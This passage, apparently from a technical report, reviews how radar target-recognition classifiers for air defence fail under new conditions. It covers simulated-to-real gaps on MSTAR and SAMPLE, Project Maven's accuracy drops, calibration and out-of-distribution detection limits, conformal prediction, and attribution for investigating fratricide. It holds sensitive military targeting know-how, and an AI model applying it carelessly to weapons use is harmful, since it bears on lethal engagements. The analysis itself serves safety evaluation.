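*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports tests of networks on real MSTAR images after training only on simulated ones. The vehicle models used in the simulations were not adjusted to fit the test images. Accuracy was 80.58% with one simulator, 86.35% with another and 87.91% with both. Networks trained on real MSTAR images score about 99%, roughly 11 points above the best of these results. The networks trained on simulated images sometimes confused two Soviet tanks, the T-62 and the T-72,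 and counting these as one class raises their score to 92.14%.

The true loss may be smaller than 11 points, because networks trained on real MSTAR images can use the fields as clues, which networks trained on simulated vehicles probably can't do unless the simulated ground copies the real fields.

Another common test uses SAMPLE, a set of 1,345 pairs of real and simulated images. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) explains why this test makes simulation look better than it is. The images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle, and SAMPLE's makers matched the simulated images to the real ones using detailed records of the actual vehicles, which nobody would have for most enemy weapons.

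*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that networks trained on SAMPLE's simulated images classified about 90% of the real ones correctly. The experimenters then changed the data so that the simulated T-72 and BMP-2 no longer matched the real vehicles, and they stopped aligning the real images with the simulated ones. Accuracy fell to 49%. Randomly shifting the training images raised it to 66%, so misalignment had caused a good part of the loss. Three quarters of the simulated training images still showed vehicles that matched the real ones, and an army facing a new missile would usually be worse off.

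### Aircraft and drones

There is much less evidence on aircraft. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) notes that large studies of measured range profiles are scarce and that aircraft are underrepresented in the large databases.

Even a small turn can change a range profile. Take a jet flying straight at the radar, with a wingtip 7 metres from its centreline. When the jet turns, the wingtip moves towards or away from the radar by

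7 × sin(turn angle) metres.

A turn of about 4 degrees moves the wingtip's echo into the next range cell when cells are half a metre long, and 1.2 degrees is enough when they are 15 centimetres long. Finer radar resolution therefore gives a network more detail but also requires recordings from more directions.

*HRRPGraphNet* (2024) tests a change of angle on simulated F-15, F-18 and Taiwanese IDF fighters, using 15-centimetre cells. Its network learns from profiles at one elevation angle and must recognise the same aircraft at an angle 12 degrees away. Because the same software generated both sets, the test isolates the effect of angle and excludes the other differences between real radars.

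A network classifies targets better when it is given their aspect angle. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* shows this with measured profiles of ships and profiles derived from MSTAR. In use, the system has to estimate the angle because nobody measures it directly. A battery could estimate it from the track's heading, but the estimate would be poor when a jet turns sharply, which is also when the profile changes fastest.

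Jamming is another change that engineers can test in advance. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) describes a test against jammers that copy pieces of the radar's pulse and send them back. The data include simulated profiles of six aircraft, including the F-16 and B-2, and 5,661 measured profiles of five kinds of airliner. The experimenters reserved six jammer settings for testing, which measures how well a network recognises targets under new settings of a familiar jammer. This is easier than recognising them under a new kind of jammer. *JointHRRP-Net* also tests jamming on aircraft, but its jamming is computer-generated and simply added to clean profiles.

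Range profiles recorded in wet weather also differ systematically from those recorded in calm weather, according to *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026). A network trained only on summer profiles could therefore receive different profiles from the same aircraft in heavy rain.

Micro-Doppler patterns of drones recorded indoors can be very clean, but they differ from patterns in flight. *μDopplerTag* (2026) compares measurements of a drone hovering in an echo-free chamber with similar measurements outdoors. In the chamber, the rotors produced narrow, steady lines. Outdoors, the drone's movement shifted the lines, acceleration abruptly changed the blade speed, and the front and rear rotors could turn at different speeds. A written rule that looks for steady, evenly spaced lines would have the same trouble outdoors as a network trained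 on chamber recordings.

### Reports from the US Air Force and Project Maven

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) reports a well-known failure outside the laboratory, described by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

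Simpson's 90% was the confidence that the program reported while it was getting most answers wrong, though people often repeat it as the program's accuracy before the change. He didn't give the program's name, its earlier accuracy or the number of trials. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change lowered the accuracy. A fall to 25% is nevertheless in line with what Liu and colleagues measured for large changes of angle.

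The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later added satellite images. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), published by the Kyiv Independent in April 2024, repeats figures from Bloomberg on Maven's performance in Ukraine. It reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and that Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. The article gives no figure for soldiers in snow, who may also have done worse.

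In 2026 the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson published a book on the project and described more of its failures in interviews. She told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise tanks, or tell which ones had lost their turrets. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% and began to recover only after the military collected new satellite images and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she describes calls to Microsoft and Amazon to improve the algorithms overnight. She told The Wire China that the recovery took time, which would matter in the opening days of a war.

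Small changes can matter too. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that sea spray on a drone boat's lens could stop an algorithm from tracking a ship.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. By May 2022, US forces were frequently using Maven to send Ukraine the locations of possible targets, with a record of 267 in one day. This suggests that people found the system useful after retraining, but it doesn't show how often the algorithms were right, because people checked the detections.

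These accounts of Maven are not independent, because nearly all of them go back to Manson, and the Bloomberg figures from 2024 may too. They concern cameras and satellites, and they don't give the number of images behind each percentage or explain how the military counted a correct detection. They agree with the controlled experiments that new surroundings can cause large losses, but their exact figures are less trustworthy than Shaya's.

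An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. Decoys imitate a target, while camouflage, jamming or a change of shape can make a real one look like something else. Simpson saw the 2021 result as a reminder that false data could fool such programs. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) examines whether attackers who have only simulated images could find small image changes that mislead a network working on real ones. An enemy can exploit written rules too, and keeping them secret may not prevent this, because the enemy may discover a simple rule by watching what a battery shoots at.

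### Whether anyone could have predicted the loss

Engineers can predict a loss well when only the mix of familiar conditions changes. Suppose planners expect 70% of targets at angles the network has learned from, 20% at angles 15 degrees away and 10% at angles 30 degrees away. Using Shaya's averages of about 87%, 57% and 39%, the expected accuracy is

0.7 × 87% + 0.2 × 57% + 0.1 × 39% = 76%.

However, averages can mislead in a particular case. With the same 15-degree gap, accuracy ranged from 36.7% to 72.5% depending on which angles Shaya used. A planner who knew only the size of the gap would have expected a serious loss, but could have been wrong about its size by about 20 percentage points.

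New surroundings are harder to allow for. Nobody could have predicted the 22.8% score elsewhere from the 96.8% score in the training scenes. Ordinary test scores also do not show which network will cope best. Among the ten classifiers that Liu and colleagues compared, ViT had the lowest score without a change of conditions, 76.4%, and the highest when vehicles faced in new directions. Shaya's background-only test would have been a useful warning, because a network that can identify 75.6% of the vehicles from the background alone is likely to have trouble in a new place, but the test could not have shown how much.

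Unlabelled recordings from the new conditions can show that something has changed, but not always whether the change affects performance. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), which detects drones by sound, found that recordings from a second microphone formed a clearly separate group inside its network, but expected the remaining shift to have little effect on performance in one of its scenarios. *DrIFT* (2024), which covers camera detection of drones in fourteen kinds of setting, gives more encouraging evidence. One measure of its network's uncertainty tended to rise as conditions moved further from those in training and precision fell, though this does not settle whether such scores are reliable enough to act on.

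A small set of labelled examples is much better evidence. With 100 independent images from the new scenes, testers would have measured the 22.8% to within about 8 points either way, which is enough to see that the network had failed. Showing that a classifier almost never mistakes a friendly jet for a missile takes far more data, over 100,000 passes. The difficulty is getting examples before the war starts. The US military could have photographed tanks in snow before 2022, but only if someone had anticipated the need.

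These results don't show that written rules would have lost less, because all ten classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested were learned, and so were Shaya's. A fair comparison would fix a rule and a network in advance, set both to the same false-alarm rate on the original tracks, and run both on tracks from new conditions. The rule could do very badly. In the invented missile example, if friendly jets with failed transponders flew at 280 metres per second and changed their descent from 8 degrees to 12, the rule's false-alarm rate among them would rise from zero to 100%. A planner who had read the rule and knew the new descent angle could have predicted this.

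## Whether a classifier can tell that it is out of its depth

A fall in accuracy does less harm if the classifier's confidence falls with it, because the battery can then hold its fire and refer the track to a person. The Air Force program that General Simpson described reported 90% confidence while it was right about a quarter of the time. The two main remedies are calibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match the classifier's actual accuracy, and out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input resembles the training data. Calibration works well on familiar data, and detection can work well on inputs as foreign as random noise, but neither is reliable yet for a known target in new surroundings or a new target that resembles an old one.

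### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the labels it scores at 80% are right, 95% of the labels it scores at 95% are right, and so on. To check this, testers sort the labels into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its labels that are right. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 tracks with a score of 95%, and 800 of those labels are right. The accuracy in that bin is 80%, which is 15 percentage points below the average score.

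The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps over all bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin × |average score − accuracy|).

If the same classifier scores another 9,000 tracks at 99% and gets 8,910 of them right, that bin has no gap between score and accuracy. The ECE is then 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.5 points, which sounds small even though one track in ten is in a bin where scores are 15 points too high.

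ECE also depends on where testers draw the bins, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns. Suppose a classifier gives 500 tracks a score of 91% and is right about 99% of them. It gives another 500 a score of 99% and is right about 91% of them. In separate bins, each group has a gap of 8 points. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, the gap disappears because the average score and the accuracy are both 95%. A useless classifier can also have a perfect ECE. One that gave every track in the traffic of 2003 a 0.02% chance of being a missile would be calibrated, even though it could not tell a missile from a jet.

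Neural networks tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. The likely cause is the training loss. Even after a network labels nearly all its training cases correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the scores more extreme. For example, raising the score of a correct label from 95% to 99% cuts its loss from 0.05 to 0.01.

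### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is to divide the network's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before turning them into percentages. The usual conversion is the softmax formula. With raw scores z for the different classes and a temperature T, the percentage for one class is

e^(its z / T) / (sum of e^(z / T) over all classes).

Suppose a network gives a track raw scores of 4 for "jet", 1 for "anti-radiation missile" and 0 for "ballistic missile". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are 74%, 16% and 10%. Raising the temperature never changes the order, so the label stays the same and only the confidence falls. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled cases they kept out of training.

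Temperature scaling works well on familiar data. In one test on small photographs, reported in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it cut a standard network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.16% to 1.14%.

But the temperature is one fixed number, and it suits only the data that engineers used to choose it. Suppose tracks with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 are jets 74% of the time, so a temperature of 2 is correct. If the battery then moves to a place where the network gives the same scores but is right only 40% of the time, the console still shows 74%. The correct temperature would now be about 12, but nobody can work that out without labelled tracks from the new place.

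### Calibration under new conditions

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues first measured this problem on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They distorted photographs in 16 ways, at five strengths each, and compared several methods of estimating confidence. With temperature scaling, the calibration error (ECE) was low for mild distortions but rose sharply as the distortions grew. Ensembles, which average the scores of several networks trained from different random starting weights, did better as distortions grew, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

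Later results on overhead images are no more encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, first clear and then with artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling, set using 400 clear images as an army would do before a war, did not reduce the ECE under that cloud. For the models pre-trained on overhead imagery, the ECE was 40.0 points without scaling and 40.3 with it. For the others, most of them pre-trained on ordinary photographs, it was 24.1 and 25.1 points. The models' calibration ranking on clear images was almost no help in predicting which would be best calibrated under cloud.

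Using a Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Setting aside the least confident 10% of cases raised accuracy less and less as conditions worsened, and eventually not at all. This is partly because low accuracy limits the possible gain. At 34% accuracy, even if every case set aside were an error, accuracy would rise only to 38%. But a second measure, which does not fix the share of cases dropped, also showed that confidence predicted errors much less well as conditions worsened.

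These clouds were synthetic and the images optical, so the numbers don't apply to radar. Radar classifiers would probably also become overconfident in degraded conditions, because almost every model did under all three kinds of damage. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) adds that under severe changes, adjusting a model's scores after training can make its calibration worse.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes of conditions, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for calibration, about one for every ten familiar images, improved the calibration of single networks under the new conditions. The added pictures probably make the fitting procedure lower confidence in general, which would also explain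 why calibration on familiar images often got worse. For ensembles, the added pictures often did harm, and it was better to calibrate each network separately before averaging.

A network made less confident in everything will make fewer confident mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but it will also refer more ordinary jets to the crew. An air-defence battery would have to decide which of these errors is worse.

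### Four ways to flag an unfamiliar input

Calibration assumes that the right class is one of those the classifier can choose. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags inputs that score above a threshold.

The oldest method flags an input when its highest softmax percentage is low. Its weakness is that the percentages must add up to 100% across the known classes even when the input belongs to none of them, as *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* points out. In experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, most methods gave confident answers when a network trained on handwritten digits received images of letters.

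The energy score uses the raw scores before the softmax formula removes their overall level. It is based on

ln(sum of e^z over all classes),

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give 4.07, while raw scores of 1, −2 and −3 give 1.07. Softmax turns both sets into the same 94%, so only the energy score shows that the second input matched every class poorly.

A third approach measures how far an input lies from the known classes. The last layers of a network describe each input by a list of numbers, called features, and inputs of the same class tend to lie close together. The detector measures the distance from a new input to the centre of each class, or to the nearest training example, and flags the input if it is too far away. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which identifies drones by their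 radio signals, sets the limit for each class at the average distance plus three standard deviations and labels an input "unknown" if it falls outside every limit.

With the invented jets and missiles, a three-standard-deviation limit on speed catches the radar-homing drone but misses the friendly jet diving home. If the jets' speeds are spread evenly from 150 to 300 metres per second, they average 225, with a standard deviation of about 43. The drone, at 60 metres per second, is 3.8 standard deviations from the average jet and even further from the average missile, so the limit flags it. The learned classifier gave a 99.7% probability that the drone was not a missile. Missile speeds spread evenly from 600 to 900 metres per second average 750, with a standard deviation of about 87. The diving jet, at 520 metres per second, is only 2.7 standard deviations from that average, so the detector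 accepts it as a familiar missile.

Ensembles can also detect unfamiliar inputs, because networks whose scores are similar on familiar inputs may give different scores on unfamiliar ones. If five networks score a track as a missile at 99%, 95%, 70%, 20% and 6%, the average is 58%, and the wide spread is a sign that the track may be unfamiliar. This method fails if all five networks learned the same shortcut, such as recognising the field a vehicle stands in, because their scores will then be similar.

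### What the usual measures mean

Most studies report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false flags at every threshold. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes it more simply as the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random foreign one. If three familiar inputs have unfamiliarity scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two foreign ones have 3 and 5, the foreign input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

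*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) notes that AUROC does not depend on the chosen threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a battery has to choose a threshold. Another common measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Obviously foreign inputs and near ones

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test of how detectors respond to different degrees of unfamiliarity. The researchers, mainly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with heavy noise added. Their detector measures the distance from each new image to its nearest neighbour in the familiar data, and they set it to flag about 1% of familiar images. The table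 shows the range of results across four networks.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles with noise, as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated vehicles without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real vehicles, similar radar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Two of the vehicle types, radar looking down at 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100% | no correct label exists |

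The detector flagged every photograph and every image of pure noise. For images of the right vehicles, its flags were a poor guide to whether the network would be right. It flagged more of the noise-free simulated images than of the real ones, though the networks labelled the simulated ones more accurately. At the steeper angle, it flagged 96% of the images for one network that was right 81% of the time, and 88% for another that was right 26% of the time. Only 114 images came from that angle, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

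Flags were of some use for single images. The best of the four networks correctly labelled 92% of the accepted real images and 78% of the flagged ones. The detector caught 96 of that network's 172 errors, but it also flagged 336 images that the network had labelled correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detector cannot replace measuring accuracy.

A new type of target poses a different problem from a familiar target seen at a new angle. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two types of ship in satellite radar images and tested whether the classifiers could recognise a third type as new. The table gives the best AUROC among six models.

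| Image set | Ship type left out | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip (detail of about 1.5 m) | Cargo | 63% | 60% |
| Same | Fishing | 42% | 66% |
| Same | Tanker | 43% | 88% |
| OpenSARShip (about 20 m) | Cargo | 46% | 58% |
| Same | Fishing | 75% | 83% |
| Same | Tanker | 58% | 48% |

Distance usually worked better than confidence, but it detected tankers easily in one set of images and slightly worse than guessing in the other. Softmax figures below 50% mean that the networks tended to assign higher confidence to the new ships than to the ones they had learned. The figures are also for the best of six models, chosen after the results were known, so someone choosing a model in advance would probably get worse results.

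A classifier's accuracy on known classes doesn't show whether it can detect unknown ones. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated the micro-Doppler patterns of birds, three known drones and two unlisted ones. Their networks labelled 78% to 91% of the known targets correctly, but the AUROC for detecting the unlisted drones was between 45% and 56%, about the same as guessing. In most versions, the networks' features separated the two unlisted drones from each other almost perfectly, so the information that these drones differed was present, but the detector, a boundary drawn around the known classes, failed to use it.

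None of these tests used crewed aircraft. A variant of a known jet, such as an F-16 with different weapons under its wings, would probably be more common than a wholly new type and harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

### How many tracks the crew would have to check

A detector that wrongly flags 10% of familiar tracks would refer 4,100 of the 41,000 sorties of 2003 to a person. Over 30 days, that is about 137 a day, or one every ten and a half minutes, even if each aircraft passed only one battery. If ten new enemy objects appeared in that time and the detector caught seven, about one flag in 590 would be correct, and crews would soon learn to dismiss the flags.

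Raising the threshold leaves fewer tracks to check but lets more foreign tracks through. Suppose the unfamiliarity scores of familiar and foreign tracks follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 90%.

| Familiar tracks flagged | Referrals in 41,000 sorties | Foreign tracks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,100 | 70% |
| 1% | 410 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 10% |

At a workload the crews could handle, this detector would therefore miss most of what it was meant to find, despite its AUROC of 90%.

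Designers can reduce referrals much further by running the detector only on tracks that the battery might otherwise fire at. In the earlier guarded design, 4 of 10,000 friendly tracks met all the hard conditions, or about 16 in 41,000 sorties. If the detector flagged a tenth of those, the crew would have one or two extra tracks to check. The true number would be higher, because silent jets diving from outside the corridor are unusual and a detector would flag more than a tenth of them, but it could not exceed 16. This arrangement protects friendly pilots but cannot catch the slow drone, which never reaches the detector.

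The battery also needs a default action while a person decides, because an unfamiliar track could be a damaged jet or an enemy missile of a type nobody has recorded.

### Conformal prediction

Another way to handle uncertainty is to give the crew more than one label. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. Lehmann and colleagues listed it among the established methods but did not test it.

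Suppose engineers want the set to contain the true class at least 90% of the time. They take 99 tracks of known class that they did not use in training and note the percentage the network gave to each track's true class. They sort these percentages from highest to lowest, and the 90th is 15%. The system then returns every class that scores at least 15% for a new track. If the network gives a track 74% for "jet", 16% for "anti-radiation missile" and 10% for "ballistic missile", the crew sees "jet or anti-radiation missile".

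The guarantee follows from counting. If the new track comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the percentage the network gives its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it reaches the cut-off. This holds however good or bad the network is, although a poor network returns larger sets.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new tracks could be shuffled together without changing the odds of any particular order. A change in conditions breaks this assumption. If the network in a new theatre gives the true class less than 15% on four tracks in ten, the sets contain the true class only 60% of the time, although the software's stated rate is still 90%. If an object belongs to a new class, the set can never contain that class. An empty set would be a warning, but it can't occur in this example because the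 highest of three percentages is always at least 33%.

When the mix of inputs changes, engineers can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to old tracks that resemble those in the field. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives two conditions for this correction: the probability of each class for given measurements must stay the same, and the old data must include every kind of input that occurs in the field. Friendly jets that begin to dive like missiles break the first condition, and a type of missile missing from that data breaks the second.

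Even when conditions do not change, the guarantee applies only to the average over all tracks. With nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights, label sets that always contained "jet" and never "missile" would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Engineers can set a separate guarantee for each class, but they need enough examples of each. To guarantee that at most 1 in 41,000 friendly jets gets a set without "jet", they need at least 40,999 recorded jets. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including "jet" in every set.

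### What no detector can guarantee

Better detectors will not remove the problem completely. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings no method can learn to reliably detect every unknown class that might appear.

Suppose a detector has learned from friendly jets only, and a silent track appears at 280 metres per second, descending at 12 degrees. In one possible war, nine in ten such tracks are friendly jets and one is a new enemy aircraft. In another, the proportions are reversed. The detector should accept the track in the first war and flag it in the second. But its training data contain only friendly jets and are identical in both wars, so it must give the same answer in both, and in one of them it will be wrong about nine in ten of these tracks. More recordings of jets can't help, because they don't show how often enemy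 aircraft produce such tracks.

The difficulty is that known and unknown objects can overlap. If every new object were clearly different from the familiar ones, a detector could learn what the familiar ones look like and flag the rest. Fang and colleagues point out that the conditions behind some of their theorems may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) no longer require one fixed amount of training data to be enough in every case, and several of the negative results then become positive. This is of limited use to a test planner, since nobody can say beforehand how much data a given case requires.

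A classifier can therefore recognise particular kinds of object as unknown, and engineers can measure how well it does this for each kind they think of. This ability is harder to rely on in war, because an enemy who knows that batteries flag strange tracks has a reason to make a missile or drone resemble a friendly jet.

### "Unknown" as a written outcome

Written rules usually give no confidence score. When a track only just passes a rule's limits, an operator has reason to doubt the classification, but the margin is not a probability. The invented missile rule also has only two outcomes, so it classifies the radar-homing drone as "not a missile", along with ordinary friendly jets.

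Engineers could add an "unknown" outcome to a rule-based classifier, as Patriot's designers did for identification. For example, a new rule could label any track closing below 150 metres per second, or between 300 and 600, as unknown, because no recorded jet or missile flew at those speeds. The drone at 60 metres per second would be unknown, as would the friendly jet diving at 520, which the three-standard-deviation limit accepted as a missile. Anyone who reads the rule can see which tracks it will refer to the crew, and can object if jets often fly at those speeds.

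A rule that labels a target "unknown" when its measurements fall outside the known ranges is a hand-written out-of-distribution detector, and it can work surprisingly well when one measurement separates the classes. In Kulhandjian and Aslanyan's simulation, the rate at which wings or rotor blades pass is 3 to 12 times a second for birds, 140 to 240 for two of the known drones and 285 to 330 for the third. The two unlisted drones have rates of 100 to 130 and 360 to 500, so a rule based on this rate would catch both, while the learned detectors did little better than guessing. The rule would need an echo clean enough to measure the rate, and it would miss any new drone whose rate fell within a known range.

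Designers can put the same check in front of a network, so this is more a reason to write down what is known about targets than a reason to avoid learning. Nobody can write such limits for the 80,000 values of a spectrogram, so a learned detector is the only option there.

Neither kind of check would probably have saved the Tornado, because there was nothing unfamiliar about its descent.

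## Whether a learned classifier's mistake can be explained and repaired

If no check flags a track and the battery shoots down a friendly jet, an inquiry has to find out why, and engineers have to prevent it from happening again. After the Tornado's loss, investigators could name changes that would have prevented it because Patriot's criteria were explicit. With a learned classifier, they could find such changes by experiment, but it would be harder to derive a general explanation from them or to correct the fault without causing new ones.

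### Replaying the error

Suppose the invented learned classifier led a battery to shoot down the friendly jet that dived home at 520 metres per second and 20 degrees with a dead transponder. The classifier scored the jet at 55%. If the battery logged the measurements and investigators have the same version of the classifier, they can run it again and get the same score. They can then change one measurement at a time to find what flips the label. Lowering the speed to 500 metres per second, lowering the angle to 18 degrees, or adding a valid IFF reply would each flip it.

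These findings are as certain as those from a written rule, but they apply only to this jet. In a large network, the speed limit could be quite different for a jet that descends at another angle or carries other weapons. The written rule's limit of 250 metres per second applies to every track, and a reviewer could have objected to it before the war. The learned limit of 500 appears only when someone runs the classifier on a silent jet descending at 20 degrees, so nobody could have objected to it in advance.

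With three measurements, more replays close this gap. A computer can run all 36,000 combinations of 200 speeds, 90 angles and both IFF states in seconds, and people could review the resulting chart in advance. A spectrogram of 80,000 values has far too many combinations to chart, so investigators need tools to find which values to look at.

### Dividing the blame among the inputs

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a score. The simplest, a saliency map, shows how steeply the score changes with each input. It can mislead when a score is near its limit. For the invented missile that scored 98%, an extra metre per second raises the score by 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points for the diving jet. The map would make speed look about 14 times less important for the missile than for the jet, although speed contributed most to the missile's score.

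Shapley values compare the track with a baseline instead. Software switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual ones, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages the change that each input causes. For the diving jet, the result depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Share from speed | Share from angle | Share from missing IFF reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet at 240 m/s, 2°, valid reply | 42% | 27% | 30% |
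| Jet at 450 m/s, 2°, silent | 28% | 72% | 0% |

Both rows are correct answers to different questions. An inquiry given only the second might conclude that the dead transponder played no part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many such failures to choices that researchers leave unstated. Standard Shapley methods also assume that inputs are independent, but neighbouring radar values usually are not. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, warn that this assumption can produce erroneous explanations.

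### Testing the explanations

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests that any explanation of a network should pass. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, which should change the saliency map. The other trains a network on random labels, which teach it nothing useful about the classes, so its maps should no longer mark the features that distinguish them. Some popular methods failed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method whose maps still showed a bird's outline after the weights were randomized. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed.

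Even grading the maps is difficult, because the result can depend on how the test is done. A common test removes the regions that a map marks as most important and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tried this on a network that classifies breast scans. When they painted the regions black, the mapping methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, where lower is better, about the same as a random map (0.355). When they removed the regions from the network's calculations instead, the best methods scored 0.336, much better than the random map (0.512).

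Range profiles are sequences of values, so tests on time series are more relevant to them. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used artificial data in which the experimenters knew the right answer. Explanations for one class scored better against that answer in seven of eight datasets, but explanations for the other class scored better on the removal test in six.

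Explanation methods may also be worse at finding the effects of something missing than of something added. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that a Shapley-based method, tested on features inside a language model, had an AUROC of 79% for finding the features affected by an insertion but only 52% for a deletion, where guessing would give 50%. If radar networks behave similarly, an error caused by a missing echo would be harder to explain than one caused by an extra echo.

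The most relevant comparison is *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a 2024 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to six networks that classify military vehicles in radar images. The resulting maps of which parts of an image influenced the classification varied widely, and no method was clearly best. Several methods used a black image as the baseline, which gives a vehicle's radar shadow no influence because the shadow is already black. Bauer and colleagues recommend using several methods and measuring how far to trust each.

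### A fault that attribution did find

Attribution has nevertheless exposed a fault in radar classifiers, which is their reliance on clutter, the radar return from the ground around a vehicle. Shaya describes an earlier study by Heiligers and Huizing in which a network labelled 97.6% of MSTAR images correctly. Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions supporting a label, indicated that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Shaya later confirmed that clutter was enough, in an experiment where a network still named most vehicles after they had been removed from the images. Schumacher and colleagues had already warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were exploiting clutter.

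*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* tested a possible cause of networks' reliance on background clutter. It divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, so eight combinations of regions were enough to calculate each region's Shapley value, a measure of its contribution to the network's output. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks and was highest in the network with the best test accuracy. The researchers suspected that the networks were using the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground, which followed the same pattern across vehicle types in the training and test images. When they varied that ratio at random, clutter's share fell. Large networks still used the texture of the ground, so relative brightness was only part of the cause.

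An inquiry could follow the same steps, using attribution to suggest a cause and an experiment to check it. It should not judge an attribution map by whether it looks sensible. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) criticises Grad-CAM because its maps sometimes highlight the background of radar images, but such a map is accurate if the network is using the background.

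### Finding the smallest change that flips the label

A counterfactual input is a changed version of the input that receives a different label. For the diving jet, "the same jet at 500 metres per second" is useful because a pilot could have flown it. The search can also return a change from which no pilot or engineer could learn anything. Suppose a score depends on 80,000 values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 0.00025 in the direction that lowers z reduces z by 0.2, enough to bring a score of 55% down to 50%.

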